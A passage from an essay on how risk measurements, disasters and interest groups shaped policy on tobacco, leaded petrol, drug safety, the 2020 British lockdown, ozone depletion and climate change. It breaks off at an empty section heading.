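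Officials also had a better reason for banning flavours. A national survey in 2019 found that about 27% of American high-school students had vaped in the previous month, and Michigan's officials had declared teenage vaping an emergency shortly before they announced the ban. This closely matches Kingdon's description of how a proposal waiting for one problem can go through when attention turns to another. Measurement of teenage vaping helped produce the proposal, and the injuries helped determine when states acted on it. An official who waited three months for the laboratory results could have targeted the right product, but by then the public might have lost interest.

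### Countries with the same evidence

Governments with access to the same medical journals acted years apart. Cigarette advertising on television ended in Britain in 1965, in the United States in 1971 and in Australia in 1976. Australia's Cabinet considered the evidence as early as 1960, according to *Promoting smoking and fighting cancer in Australian migrant newspapers, 1930–60*. The health minister then announced that the findings came from the highest medical authorities, but that smoking was otherwise a matter for "private decision". Three years later the Cabinet left any action to the states. Differences in the evidence can't explain much of this variation in timing, so most of it must come from politics.

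Evidence explains New Zealand's record even less well. In 2022 its parliament passed a law permanently banning tobacco sales to anyone born after a certain date. A new government repealed the ban in 2024, before it took effect, after saying that tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts. The science had not changed in those two years, and the revenue argument was much the same as Macmillan's.

The Maldives enacted a similar ban in May 2025, according to the University of Bath's *Tobacco control researchers welcome the landmark Tobacco and Vapes Act*. The United Kingdom followed on 29 April 2026. From 1 January 2027, shops there may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, even once they are adults, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco*. In *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026), the government reports around 80,000 deaths a year from smoking and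 5.3 million smokers. Britain had known for more than sixty years that smoking caused lung cancer, but by then most men no longer smoked, and tobacco duty supplied roughly 1% of government revenue, down from 16% in 1950.

This record best supports Kingdon's account, with interests explaining much of the timing. Lung cancer usually appears decades after the first cigarette, and some people who have never smoked get it too, so no single death could have revealed the cause. Without the measurements, governments would have had little reason to treat cigarettes as more than a nuisance. The measurements changed many ministers' beliefs within about a decade, and gave Godber, the Royal College and later campaigners evidence to use each time they pressed for action. But governments mostly waited until they had less to lose by acting, or until the people at risk included those who had never chosen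 to smoke.

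## Public health: leaded petrol, drug disasters and the first Covid-19 lockdowns

Tobacco may be a poor guide to other hazards, because few of them bring in as much tax or have as many voters as customers. Risk measurements influenced policy on leaded petrol, medicines and Covid-19 to very different degrees. A national blood survey probably helped reverse the American government's plans for leaded petrol. Poisonings and birth defects shaped American drug laws more than any estimate of risk did. A famous projection got much of the credit for Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown, although the government had largely changed its policy before scientists published the projection.

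### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924, five workers who handled the concentrated liquid at a New Jersey refinery became delirious and died, and dozens more fell ill. Newspapers called the product "loony gas", New York City banned it, and in May 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales.

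The halt lasted about a year. The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had seven months to examine 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. It found no clear case of lead poisoning from petrol, but its members warned that harm might appear only after years of exposure and asked for more research. Congress didn't pay for it, and the lead industry funded most of the studies for the next four decades.

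The workers' deaths had drawn attention to the smaller risk, the one to workers themselves. Companies could reduce that risk with ventilation and closed equipment, but these measures didn't protect children from exhaust fumes, and nobody could identify a child whom the fumes had killed.

Regulators returned to lead in the 1970s, partly because it ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to meet new pollution limits. Newell and Rogers, two economists, date the phasedown from 1974, when the EPA introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol for new cars with converters. For health reasons, the agency also began to limit the lead in ordinary petrol. The Reagan administration took office promising to cut regulation, and in February 1982 the EPA proposed to relax or drop the limits, but that October it tightened them.

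Between February and October, officials received results from a national health and nutrition survey that had taken blood from nearly 10,000 Americans between 1976 and 1980. Over those years, the amount of lead in American petrol fell by 50% and average blood lead fell by 37%, according to a summary by the Cry Wolf Project (1983), which collects evidence against industry's warnings about regulation. Blood lead fell by 5.4 micrograms per decilitre, from about 14.6 to 9.2.

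If petrol had been the only source of lead in people's blood, halving it should have halved their blood lead. The smaller fall suggests that petrol supplied about three-quarters of the lead:

37 / 50 = 0.74

This is crude, because people may also have been getting less lead from food and paint. Joseph Annest and colleagues, who analysed the survey, thought changes in diet and paint were unlikely to explain the trend. The trend remained after they allowed for age, race, income, season and region.

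Opponents of regulation had few grounds for dismissing these results, because the federal statisticians who ran the survey had designed it to study Americans' health in general and had no obvious stake in petrol. Officials could also see a remedy in the results, since blood lead had fallen as refiners used less lead.

Even so, in May 1982 Kenneth Clarke, a British health minister, told Parliament that it was not possible to determine from the survey's report how far petrol affected blood lead, though he acknowledged a "close similarity" between the two declines. The British government nevertheless accepted the case for unleaded petrol in April 1983, on the day a royal commission recommended it. By then a well-organised campaign had been pressing ministers for more than a year.

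The EPA went much further in March 1985, when it cut the American limit from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.1, with an intermediate step in July and the full cut in January 1986. Its economists had prepared the case. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, estimated what the cut would do in 1986, in 1983 dollars:

| Effect in 1986 | Value |
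|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in adults, with fewer heart attacks and strokes | $5.9 billion |
| Less car maintenance | $0.9 billion |
| Healthier children | $0.6 billion |
| Less of other air pollutants | $0.2 billion |
| Better fuel economy | $0.2 billion |
| Total benefits | $7.8 billion |
| Extra cost of refining | $0.6 billion |

The blood pressure estimate made up three-quarters of the benefit, but it was also the newest and most disputable estimate. The EPA did not rely on it to justify the rule. Without it, benefits still exceeded costs by about $1.3 billion, so an official could reject the largest estimate and still reach the same decision.

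The order of events also suggests that the analysis influenced the decision. The economists produced a draft in March 1984, and the EPA proposed the cut that August, under the same president whose officials had wanted looser limits two years before. In a later review of 15 of its economic analyses, the EPA credited this one with $6.7 billion in net benefits, the most of any, and calculated that the 15 together had returned $1,000 for every dollar they cost to prepare. However, the agency was evaluating its own work, and the calculation holds only if the agency would not have made the same rules without the analyses.

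*Leading the Charge*, a history of the phasedown, attributes the reversal mainly to interests. The public strongly opposed deregulation. Refiners who had already paid for equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead did not want their competitors to escape the same expense. Small refineries that couldn't afford the equipment could buy "lead rights" from companies that used less lead than they were allowed. These interests explain the 1982 decision at least as well as the survey does, but they are a weaker explanation for the size of the 1985 cut, which closely followed the economists' analysis.

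Pirkle, Brody and colleagues (1994) compared later surveys with the first one and found that average blood lead had kept falling and was 78% lower by 1991.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its safety. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. About 353 patients had taken it, so the risk of death was

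105 / 353 ≈ 30%.

When a medicine kills nearly a third of the people who take it, and most of the deaths occur within days or weeks, doctors can find the cause without following 34,000 people for 20 years.

At the time, companies did not need government approval to sell a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize this one only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the sale would have been legal.

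FDA officials had wanted a stronger law since Roosevelt's election in 1932. *Part II*, an FDA history, lists their requests, including food standards, a ban on false claims for drugs, powers over cosmetics and medical devices, and factory inspections. A senator introduced the first bill in 1933. That year the FDA assembled an exhibition of dangerous products, which a journalist called the "Chamber of Horrors". One exhibit was about a woman who went blind after using an eyelash dye. The bill still didn't pass, so a vivid case was evidently not enough. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes five years of fighting between interest groups before Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938.

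The poisonings led officials to add what became the law's most important clause. It required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, and gave the FDA 60 days to object. The bill already in Congress had not required this. ACSH, an American advocacy group, describes letters to Roosevelt from mothers of the victims, and women's organisations that rallied for the strongest possible bill. Kingdon's theory therefore explains only part of this law, because most of the text existed before the disaster but officials wrote the crucial clause afterwards.

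Congress might have passed a law in 1938 anyway. One of the longest disputes was over who should police drug advertising, and Congress removed that major obstacle in March 1938 by giving the job to the Federal Trade Commission. If this explanation is right, the disaster affected the law's contents more than whether it passed. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has shown how FDA officials exploited opportunities to extend their influence, according to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason Foundation's review of his history of the agency. Officials who already want a power have an incentive to present a disaster as proof that they need it.

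Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959 because he thought drugs cost too much. His 1961 bill would have weakened drug patents and required companies to prove that their products worked, but by June 1962 other senators had removed much of it. In July the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept a sedative called thalidomide off the American market. In other countries, mostly in Europe, thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Photographs of the children appeared in newspapers and magazines, and Congress unanimously passed a strengthened bill in October.

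Thalidomide had little to do with most of Kefauver's proposals. It worked well as a sedative, so a rule that drugs must be effective would not have stopped it, and the 1938 law had already let Kelsey hold it back on safety grounds. The disaster exposed a gap in the rules on testing, because the manufacturer had given the drug to about 20,000 Americans in what it called trials. The new law closed part of that gap, but Congress never restored the limits on patents. Kefauver's hearings had probably made some kind of law likely, but the state of the bill in June suggests that the law would have been weak without thalidomide.

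Photographs of injured children led to the 1962 law, which required companies to show "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that each new drug was effective. The FDA could refuse a drug if the results were poor.

Carpenter and Sin (2007) note in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars of regulation commonly say new laws follow tragedies. Famous examples can make this pattern look more regular than it is. Several of the major American drug and medical device laws listed in *History of Federal Regulation*, such as the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 and the Waxman-Hatch Act of 1984, followed no well-known disaster. Some drug disasters also changed no law, and hardly anyone collects those cases.

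### Report 9 and the British lockdown

On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), known as Report 9. They projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public responded to the virus. A week later, Boris Johnson ordered people to stay at home, and many accounts treat the report as the cause of that order.

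The projection depended mostly on how many people each infected person would infect at the start of the epidemic and what share of infected people would die. The researchers assumed that each person would infect 2.4 others and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6, according to CEBM's *Impact assessment of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality* (2020). They assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die and that those who recovered would stay immune for the length of the epidemic.

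A simple formula gives nearly the same answer as their computer model, which simulated households, schools and workplaces. If people mix at random, the share who eventually catch the virus, z, satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−2.4z)

which gives about 88%. The computer model put the share at 81%, since people in real life mostly meet the same few others. Multiplying by a population of about 65 million and the 0.9% death rate gives

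65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 470,000.

The full model, which varied the risk of death by age, arrived at 510,000.

If the true death rate had been half as high, the projection would have halved too. The estimate of hospital demand was more important for ministers. Their plan was "mitigation", which meant slowing the epidemic without stopping it. Report 9 estimated that even the best version would need eight times as many critical care beds as Britain could provide. The plan could have worked only if the virus had been about an eighth as severe, so the uncertainty about severity hardly affected the conclusion.

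Little of this was new to the government. Hallett, who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month" and said in her statement on the *Module 2 Report* that ministers already knew the worst case, in which up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. By early March, planners were using a death rate of 1% in that scenario. Multiplying the two rates by the UK population gives more than 500,000 deaths.

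Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, thought that officials were treating such projections as unlikely to come true. In his witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he described asking Downing Street officials at a 10 March meeting of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. Later that day he wrote to one of them that the worst outcome would be to choose mitigation, decide later that its consequences were unacceptable, and have to change policy in the middle of a crisis, as happened within five days.

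| Date in March 2020 | Evidence and advice | Government's response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Advisers estimate that hospital demand would greatly exceed supply in the worst case | Publishes a plan to contain and then delay the virus |
| 10 | Ferguson warns of 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day | Keeps the plan |
| 13 | First hospital surveillance data arrive; NHS officials say they could not cope | Starts drafting a new plan in Downing Street |
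| 14–15 | Imperial's slides compare mitigation with stopping the epidemic | Largely abandons mitigation |
| 16 | Ministers hear that 55 patients are in intensive care; Imperial publishes Report 9 at 5pm | Advises people to avoid non-essential contact |
| 18–20 | Cases continue to rise | Announces the closure of schools, then pubs and restaurants |
| 23 | London's mayor has warned that people are ignoring the advice | Orders people to stay at home |

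The published report came too late to cause the change of strategy. Ferguson said it reflected a decision the government had fundamentally made the day before. But the government already had much of the modelling behind the report. One of the whiteboards Johnson's advisers used on 13 March listed "4k people a day dying at peak" as the result of the current plan, according to BBC News' *Dominic Cummings*. That figure is the lower end of the range Ferguson had given on 10 March, so the advisers were probably using the modellers' figures when they abandoned the plan.

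If the same figures were already available on 10 March, something else must explain why the advisers changed their minds on the 13th. The best candidate is evidence from hospitals. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says it was clear by the 13th that there were several times more cases than scientists had estimated. At that day's SAGE meeting, Ferguson asked the NHS representatives whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation plans. They said "No", which he had not heard them say on the record before. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* reports that the notebook of a Downing Street official at the meeting contained the words "WE ARE NOT READY".

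The minutes of the government's emergency committee on 16 March, quoted by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, support this explanation. They include a recommendation for further action "on the basis of the NHS capacity model", followed by the number of deaths and of patients in intensive care. The committee used both a model and a count, though the count covered only 55 patients. In evidence reported by The Independent (*Boris Johnson blames NHS 'bed blocking' for first Covid lockdown*), Johnson later complained that the need to protect the NHS had forced him into "extreme measures", and blamed the shortage of beds on patients who were well enough to leave. He had reason to shift the blame to hospitals, but his account agrees with the minutes.

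The influence of scenes from Italy is harder to assess. In late February, Italian authorities ordered people in parts of Lombardy to stay at home, and Italy locked down nationally on 9 March. Johnson went to a rugby match at Twickenham on 7 March and did not change strategy for another week, so pictures of crowded Italian wards were evidently not enough to persuade him by themselves. They may have made the British projections easier to believe once British hospitals began to fill. A graph on another whiteboard, from 14 March, had the label "100,000+ people dying in corridors", which sounds closer to news reports from Bergamo than to a model's output.

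Italy's influence on the scientists is clearer. Ferguson doubted that Chinese restrictions could stop the virus until Chinese case data persuaded him in the third week of February. After northern Italy adopted such measures, he became convinced that they were feasible in Britain. If ministers made the same inference, Italy mattered mainly because it showed that a European democracy could order a lockdown.

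The scientists' guesses about politics also affected which measurements ministers received. John Edmunds, another modeller, told the Inquiry that his committee had been slow to model lockdowns in detail because he was not sure they were "politically acceptable" (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). Ministers were saying that they would follow the science, so each side was to some extent waiting for the other. Neither the chain from measurement to rule nor Kingdon's model of separate streams includes this mutual waiting.

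Some ministers may also have failed to understand what they received. Barker's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* says that many lacked confidence in their ability to follow technical material, and that Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, wrote that Johnson was "bamboozled". A hospital manager's "No" is easier for such officials to understand than a graph of hospital demand.

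Report 9 does even less to explain why the government ordered people to stay at home on 23 March. The strictest policy it modelled was closer to the advice and closures of 16 to 20 March than to a legal order. In the following week, hospital data indicated that the epidemic was further advanced and growing faster than assumed in the model. Sadiq Khan, London's mayor, wrote to Johnson on 22 March that many Londoners were ignoring the government's advice.

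The best rival explanation for the lockdown is that Britain copied its neighbours. Italy, Spain and France had all ordered people to stay at home by 17 March, and a prime minister who kept pubs open after the rest of the region had closed theirs would have found it hard to defend a rising death toll. This probably made the decision easier, but Downing Street's private papers from 13 to 15 March are mostly about the NHS. Sweden also had access to Report 9 and kept its restaurants and primary schools open, so the projection did not compel any government to lock down.

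In the United States, Donald Trump extended his government's social distancing guidelines on 29 March. He cited a projection of up to 2.2 million American deaths, the figure in Report 9, and in the same appearance described body bags at a hospital in Queens, near where he grew up. His remarks can't show which influenced him more.

The Inquiry concluded that Britain should have locked down a week earlier, and that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020. That was 48% of the deaths in the first wave, according to Ireland (2025), in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*. This estimate also comes from a model, but the reason a week mattered so much is simple. At the fastest rate in Report 9, infections doubled every 3.8 days, so in a week without restrictions they would multiply by

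2^(7 / 3.8) ≈ 3.6.

Britain had capable modellers in February 2020 but very little testing, so nobody knew how far the epidemic had progressed there. A rough count of infections at the end of the month might have persuaded ministers sooner than a more sophisticated projection, because they already had a projection and were treating it as unlikely to come true.

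## Ozone and climate: two measured risks with different policy outcomes

In 1987 about two dozen countries agreed to halve their use of chemicals that seemed to threaten the ozone layer. They acted on weaker evidence than British ministers had in February 2020. Nobody had yet observed any harm to people, and scientists were still arguing about what had caused the one large loss of ozone they had found. Warnings about global warming are at least as old, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990.

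### From a theory to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that don't burn or poison people. By the 1970s manufacturers were using them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up unchanged into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Ozone at that height absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

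Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end of the process, so it can destroy more ozone. In the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021), Solomon, an atmospheric chemist, says each chlorine atom destroys hundreds of thousands of ozone molecules. Even so, scientists at first expected an ozone loss of only a few percent over a century.

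Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before anyone had detected ozone loss, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). An executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory that CFCs destroy ozone was "purely speculative". But in 1977 Congress allowed the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, so the agency did not have to prove damage. It banned CFCs from most aerosols in 1978. Sunstein thinks the public responded because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans required little sacrifice.

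European governments had access to the same research but did much less. Britain earned foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to the CFC producer Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) recalled that the American delegation he led once came across an official European Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

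| Date | Evidence | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | Molina and Rowland's theory; no measured loss | US bans most CFC aerosols |
| March 1985 | Models predict slow losses | Vienna Convention, with no limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | British Antarctic Survey reports the ozone hole | None |
| September 1987 | Scientists still dispute the cause of the hole | Montreal Protocol requires a cut of about 50% |
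| October 1987 | Antarctic expedition finds that chlorine is the main cause | None |
| March 1988 | Panel reports losses over the Northern Hemisphere | US ratifies the protocol |
| June 1990 | Evidence of wider losses accumulates | Governments agree in London to phase out CFCs |

### Whether the ozone hole produced the treaty

The British Antarctic Survey found that spring ozone over its station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* repeats a common version of the story, in which world leaders then "sprang into action".

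The timing doesn't fit that version well. Governments had adopted the Vienna Convention two months before the British paper appeared. The convention committed them only to research and cooperation, but the delegates also called for new talks aimed at reaching a treaty on emissions in 1987, according to State Department papers released with Benedick's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987). The schedule that led to Montreal therefore predated the paper. In the United States, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the group behind the Alar estimate, had also sued the EPA, and a court order required the agency to decide by November 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further.

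The negotiators disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered. Benedick testified that during the talks most scientists regarded it as an anomaly because their models hadn't predicted it and it might have had a natural cause. Stephen Andersen, an economist the EPA hired in 1986 to prepare for the negotiations, remembers scientists advising delegates to wait until they were sure. But Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the articles on emission limits and trade, called the discovery "one of the big events affecting the negotiations" in an oral history published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' recollections.

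Benedick's version makes the treaty look more farsighted, which may have affected his memory. A New Zealand newspaper article published two years after the hole was discovered, *Protocol expected to help save ozone*, is harder to discount because it doesn't depend on anyone's later memory. It reported that scientists' growing concern, particularly since the discovery, had hastened the protocol. Andersen suggests one way this could have happened while the hole's cause was still in doubt. Companies that used CFCs had trusted DuPont's assurances, and when they heard about the hole they "panicked" and began looking for alternatives. The discovery probably sped up the treaty and weakened industry's resistance, but countries would probably have reached some agreement without it.

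The ozone hole was an unusual focusing event because nobody could see it without instruments. According to Benedick, the computers that processed satellite data had rejected the low readings as errors, and the British team at first hesitated to publish because their figures seemed too implausible. Satellite images later made the hole vivid to people.

Measurements had a clearer effect after the signing. In February 1988, three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and in March its chairman refused, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. That month an international panel reported that the Northern Hemisphere had lost between 1.7% and 3% of its ozone. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out production. The losses were far smaller than the one over Antarctica, but they were over populated areas, and Benedick notes that the models had not predicted them for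 at least another 20 years. In September, EPA head Lee Thomas called for a complete phase-out, which the Los Angeles Times (1988), in *The Nation*, described as a major policy change. No disaster or election explains DuPont's reversal within three weeks. This is about as close as the history of regulation comes to Weiss's instrumental use, although a company, not a government, acted first.

### Skin cancer, substitutes and DuPont

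In early 1987 President Reagan's officials disagreed about what to ask for in Montreal. Most agencies accepted a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20% cut. The State Department and the EPA wanted a further 30% cut to follow automatically, but the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, and his allies opposed this.

In May the president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the freeze and the 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer, with benefits about 100 times the costs (National Security Archive, *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero*, 2024). According to White House talking points from that summer, the economists were "initially skeptical" of regulation but changed their position after examining the data. Historians rarely find such direct evidence, recorded at the time, that data changed officials' minds.

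The estimate didn't need to be precise. If the economists had overestimated the deaths tenfold, the benefits would still have been about ten times the costs. But it was less decisive for the question that actually divided the officials. The extra 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives, or

78,700 / (992,900 + 78,700) ≈ 7%

of the total. The economists thought this cut was worth its cost too, but the most impressive figures supported a step that most agencies had already accepted.

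The cost-benefit study clearly changed the economists' minds, but its effect on Reagan is much less certain. He wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not yet "have the answers", and by 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA both supported. The National Security Archive calls his change of mind "something of a mystery". George Shultz, the secretary of state, had lobbied hard for a strong treaty and warned that without one the courts or Congress might impose limits on American companies alone. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 for a strong treaty. Hodel's side had been ridiculed after reports that it wanted people to rely on hats and sunglasses. Doctors had also removed a skin cancer from Reagan's nose in 1985, and TIME reports that Shultz later suggested to film-makers that this may have helped Reagan see the danger.

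Substitutes for CFCs seem to have been only partly available when the treaty was negotiated. Many accounts say that the treaty was easy because substitutes already existed, but DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, disputes this. DuPont had stopped looking for new substitutes around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when it expected regulation. According to Shultz's letter of 1 June 1987, he believed from talks with industry that American companies could make the 20% cut with existing products and processes. For the other 30%, they would need new chemicals and would have eight to twelve years to develop them.

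Thomas said much the same in the EPA Alumni Association's *Interview with Lee Thomas* (2012). He said the 50% target came from his discussions with companies, which convinced him that they could develop substitutes if they were sure of a market. Many of the new chemicals sold for five to ten times the price of CFCs, so few customers would have bought them without a rule. DuPont also had reason to want its competitors abroad to face the same limits, and Reinstein recalled that ICI did not yet have substitutes. Estimates of the danger gave governments a reason to cut CFCs, but the size of the treaty's first cut, 50%, came mostly from what the companies thought they could do and was not a measured safe level.

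### Does greater precision bring stronger climate policy?

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Each doubling has about the same effect, so for a sensitivity of S degrees,

warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

where C is the concentration in parts per million and 280 is roughly its level before industry. At 420 parts per million, a sensitivity of 3°C implies about 1.8°C of eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone.

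The number is hard to measure because warming causes further warming. A doubling would heat the planet by only about 1.2°C if nothing else changed, but warmer air holds more water vapour, ice melts and clouds change. If each degree of warming causes another f degrees, the total is

S = 1.2 / (1 − f).

An f of 0.6 gives 3°C, but the result is 2.4°C if f is really 0.5 and 4°C if it is 0.7. Small errors about clouds therefore produce large errors in the result, particularly at the top of the range.

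In 1979 a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated climate sensitivity for the US National Academy of Sciences. One group's model gave about 2°C and another's about 4°C, and the committee added half a degree at each end to get a range of 1.5–4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has since revised the range several times. When the IPCC calls a range "likely", it means there is at least a two-in-three chance that the true value falls within it.

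| Report | Likely range | Width | Policy in the years that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 3.0°C | Almost none |
| IPCC, 1990, 1995 and 2001 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 3.0°C | UN climate convention; Kyoto Protocol |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2.0 to 4.5°C | 2.5°C | UK Climate Change Act |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 3.0°C | Paris Agreement; first net-zero laws |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4.0°C | 1.5°C | US Inflation Reduction Act, then cuts to its subsidies |

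Climate policy has not tracked the precision of climate sensitivity estimates. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement two years after the IPCC's likely range had widened again. The IPCC halved the width of that range in 2021, and the United States passed its largest climate law the next year. In 2025 Congress cut back many of that law's subsidies, although the estimate had not changed.

A narrower range might not matter if it made no difference to what governments should do, as with the exact risk of smoking. But here it did make a difference. To keep eventual warming below 2°C, carbon dioxide would have to stay below

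280 × 2^(2 / S).

The carbon dioxide concentration that would eventually warm the planet by 2°C is about 706 parts per million if climate sensitivity is 1.5°C, but only 381 if it is 4.5°C. These were the two ends of the Charney range in 1979, when the concentration was 337. It passed 381 in about 2006, while 706 was more than a century away, so the range left it unclear whether governments had decades or generations to act. Scientists have since largely ruled out the low sensitivities that would have been the best scientific argument for waiting. The 2021 range puts the 2°C limit between about 396 and 488 parts per million, and the concentration is already above 420.

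One reason for the weak response may be that climate sensitivity doesn't describe an effect voters would notice. Reagan's economists gave officials an estimate of deaths, whereas an official who learns that doubling carbon dioxide causes 3°C of warming still has to ask what that warming would do. Even the climate negotiators in the Paris experiment only partly accepted forecasts of warming.

### Hansen, Stern and the 1.5°C report

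On 23 June 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that there was only about a 1% chance that the recent warming was accidental. Much of the United States was in drought, and the temperature in Washington was about 37°C. The hearing made front pages around the country. Hansen had given senators a similar message the previous November and received little attention, so the heat probably explains most of the difference in attention.

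The attention did not lead Congress to limit carbon dioxide, even though George Bush promised during that year's election campaign to fight the greenhouse effect. The IPCC first met in November 1988, after the summer's alarm, but Benedick had already proposed a body of that kind in the summer of 1987. Benedick thinks the alarm did some harm, because environmental groups exaggerated after the hot summer and the public lost interest when the predicted disasters did not soon arrive. That is one negotiator's opinion, but it fits Kingdon's account. The policy window opened in 1988, but specialists had no proposal ready that industry could accept.

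Britain's Stern Review came closer to changing policy. In October 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern reported to the government that unchecked warming would do damage equivalent to losing at least 5% of the world's income every year, and perhaps 20%, while preventing the worst of it would cost about 1%. Two years later the House of Commons voted 463 to 3 for the Climate Change Act, which required Britain to cut its emissions by 80% by 2050.

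The campaign for the law began before the review. Friends of the Earth had been calling for binding annual cuts since 2005, and hundreds of MPs had signed a motion in support. David Cameron, the leader of the opposition, backed a bill in September 2006, which made it politically awkward for the government to refuse one. A royal commission had already recommended a 60% target in 2000. Stern's figures may have mattered most within the Treasury, which could no longer easily say that cutting emissions was bad for the economy. In October 2008 a new expert committee recommended raising the target from 60% to 80%, and ministers accepted its advice within days. Scientific and economic advice had more visible influence on the target than on the decision to have a law.

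Stern's figures also depended heavily on his choice of discount rate, the rate at which an economist reduces the value of future harm. No instrument can measure this rate. At Stern's rate of about 1.4% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $25 today, while at 4% it counts as about $2. William Nordhaus and other economists argued that Stern's rate was too low, and an official who wanted slower action could cite them without disputing any of the climate science.

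In October 2018 the IPCC published a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, which governments had requested when they adopted the Paris Agreement. The IPCC concluded that to stay near that limit, the world would have to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, removing as much carbon dioxide as it emitted. A week later the British government asked its expert committee whether to adopt a net-zero target. The committee recommended a target of 2050, which Parliament made law in June 2019.

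The report probably supplied the date, since so many governments later chose 2050. It explains the timing of Britain's law less well. That spring, schoolchildren were on strike over climate change, and protesters had blocked bridges and roads in London for days. Clean technology had also become cheaper, so the committee estimated that net zero would cost 1% to 2% of national income in 2050, about what Parliament had accepted for the weaker target in 2008. Sweden had passed a net-zero law in 2017, before the report came out. Promising a target for 2050 is much easier than cutting emissions now, and global emissions reached another record in 2024, when they should already have been falling steeply.

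### Unusual weather and legislators' votes

If vivid events drive climate policy, legislators should support it more after unusual weather in their home states. Evan Herrnstadt and Erich Muehlegger (2014) tested this with votes in the US Congress from 2004 to 2011. Members were more likely to vote for environmental bills after recent unusual weather in their home state. People in those states also searched online more often for "global warming", so the legislators may have been responding to their voters.

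Stefano Gagliarducci and colleagues (2019) studied hurricanes between 1989 and 2014. Representatives whose districts were in a hurricane's path supported more environmental regulation bills the following year, and the change persisted. But most of it came from experienced members, members in safe seats, and members who already had strong environmental records. They tended to lose votes at the next election, which may be why members in close races did not do the same.

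Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) measured how wildfires affected voting in California, where voters decide some laws directly by ballot. Among people living within 5 kilometres of a recent fire, support for costly climate-related measures rose by 5 to 6 percentage points. The effect was close to zero beyond 15 kilometres, and in strongly Republican areas at any distance.

A 5-point difference can matter in a close vote, but few people live that close to a wildfire. The hurricane and wildfire studies also suggest that disasters mostly motivate people who already accept that the climate is changing, and persuade few of those who don't. A legislator may reasonably ignore one hurricane, since it adds very little to more than a century of temperature records, but legislators who ignore hurricanes often ignore those records too.

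### Why the outcomes differed

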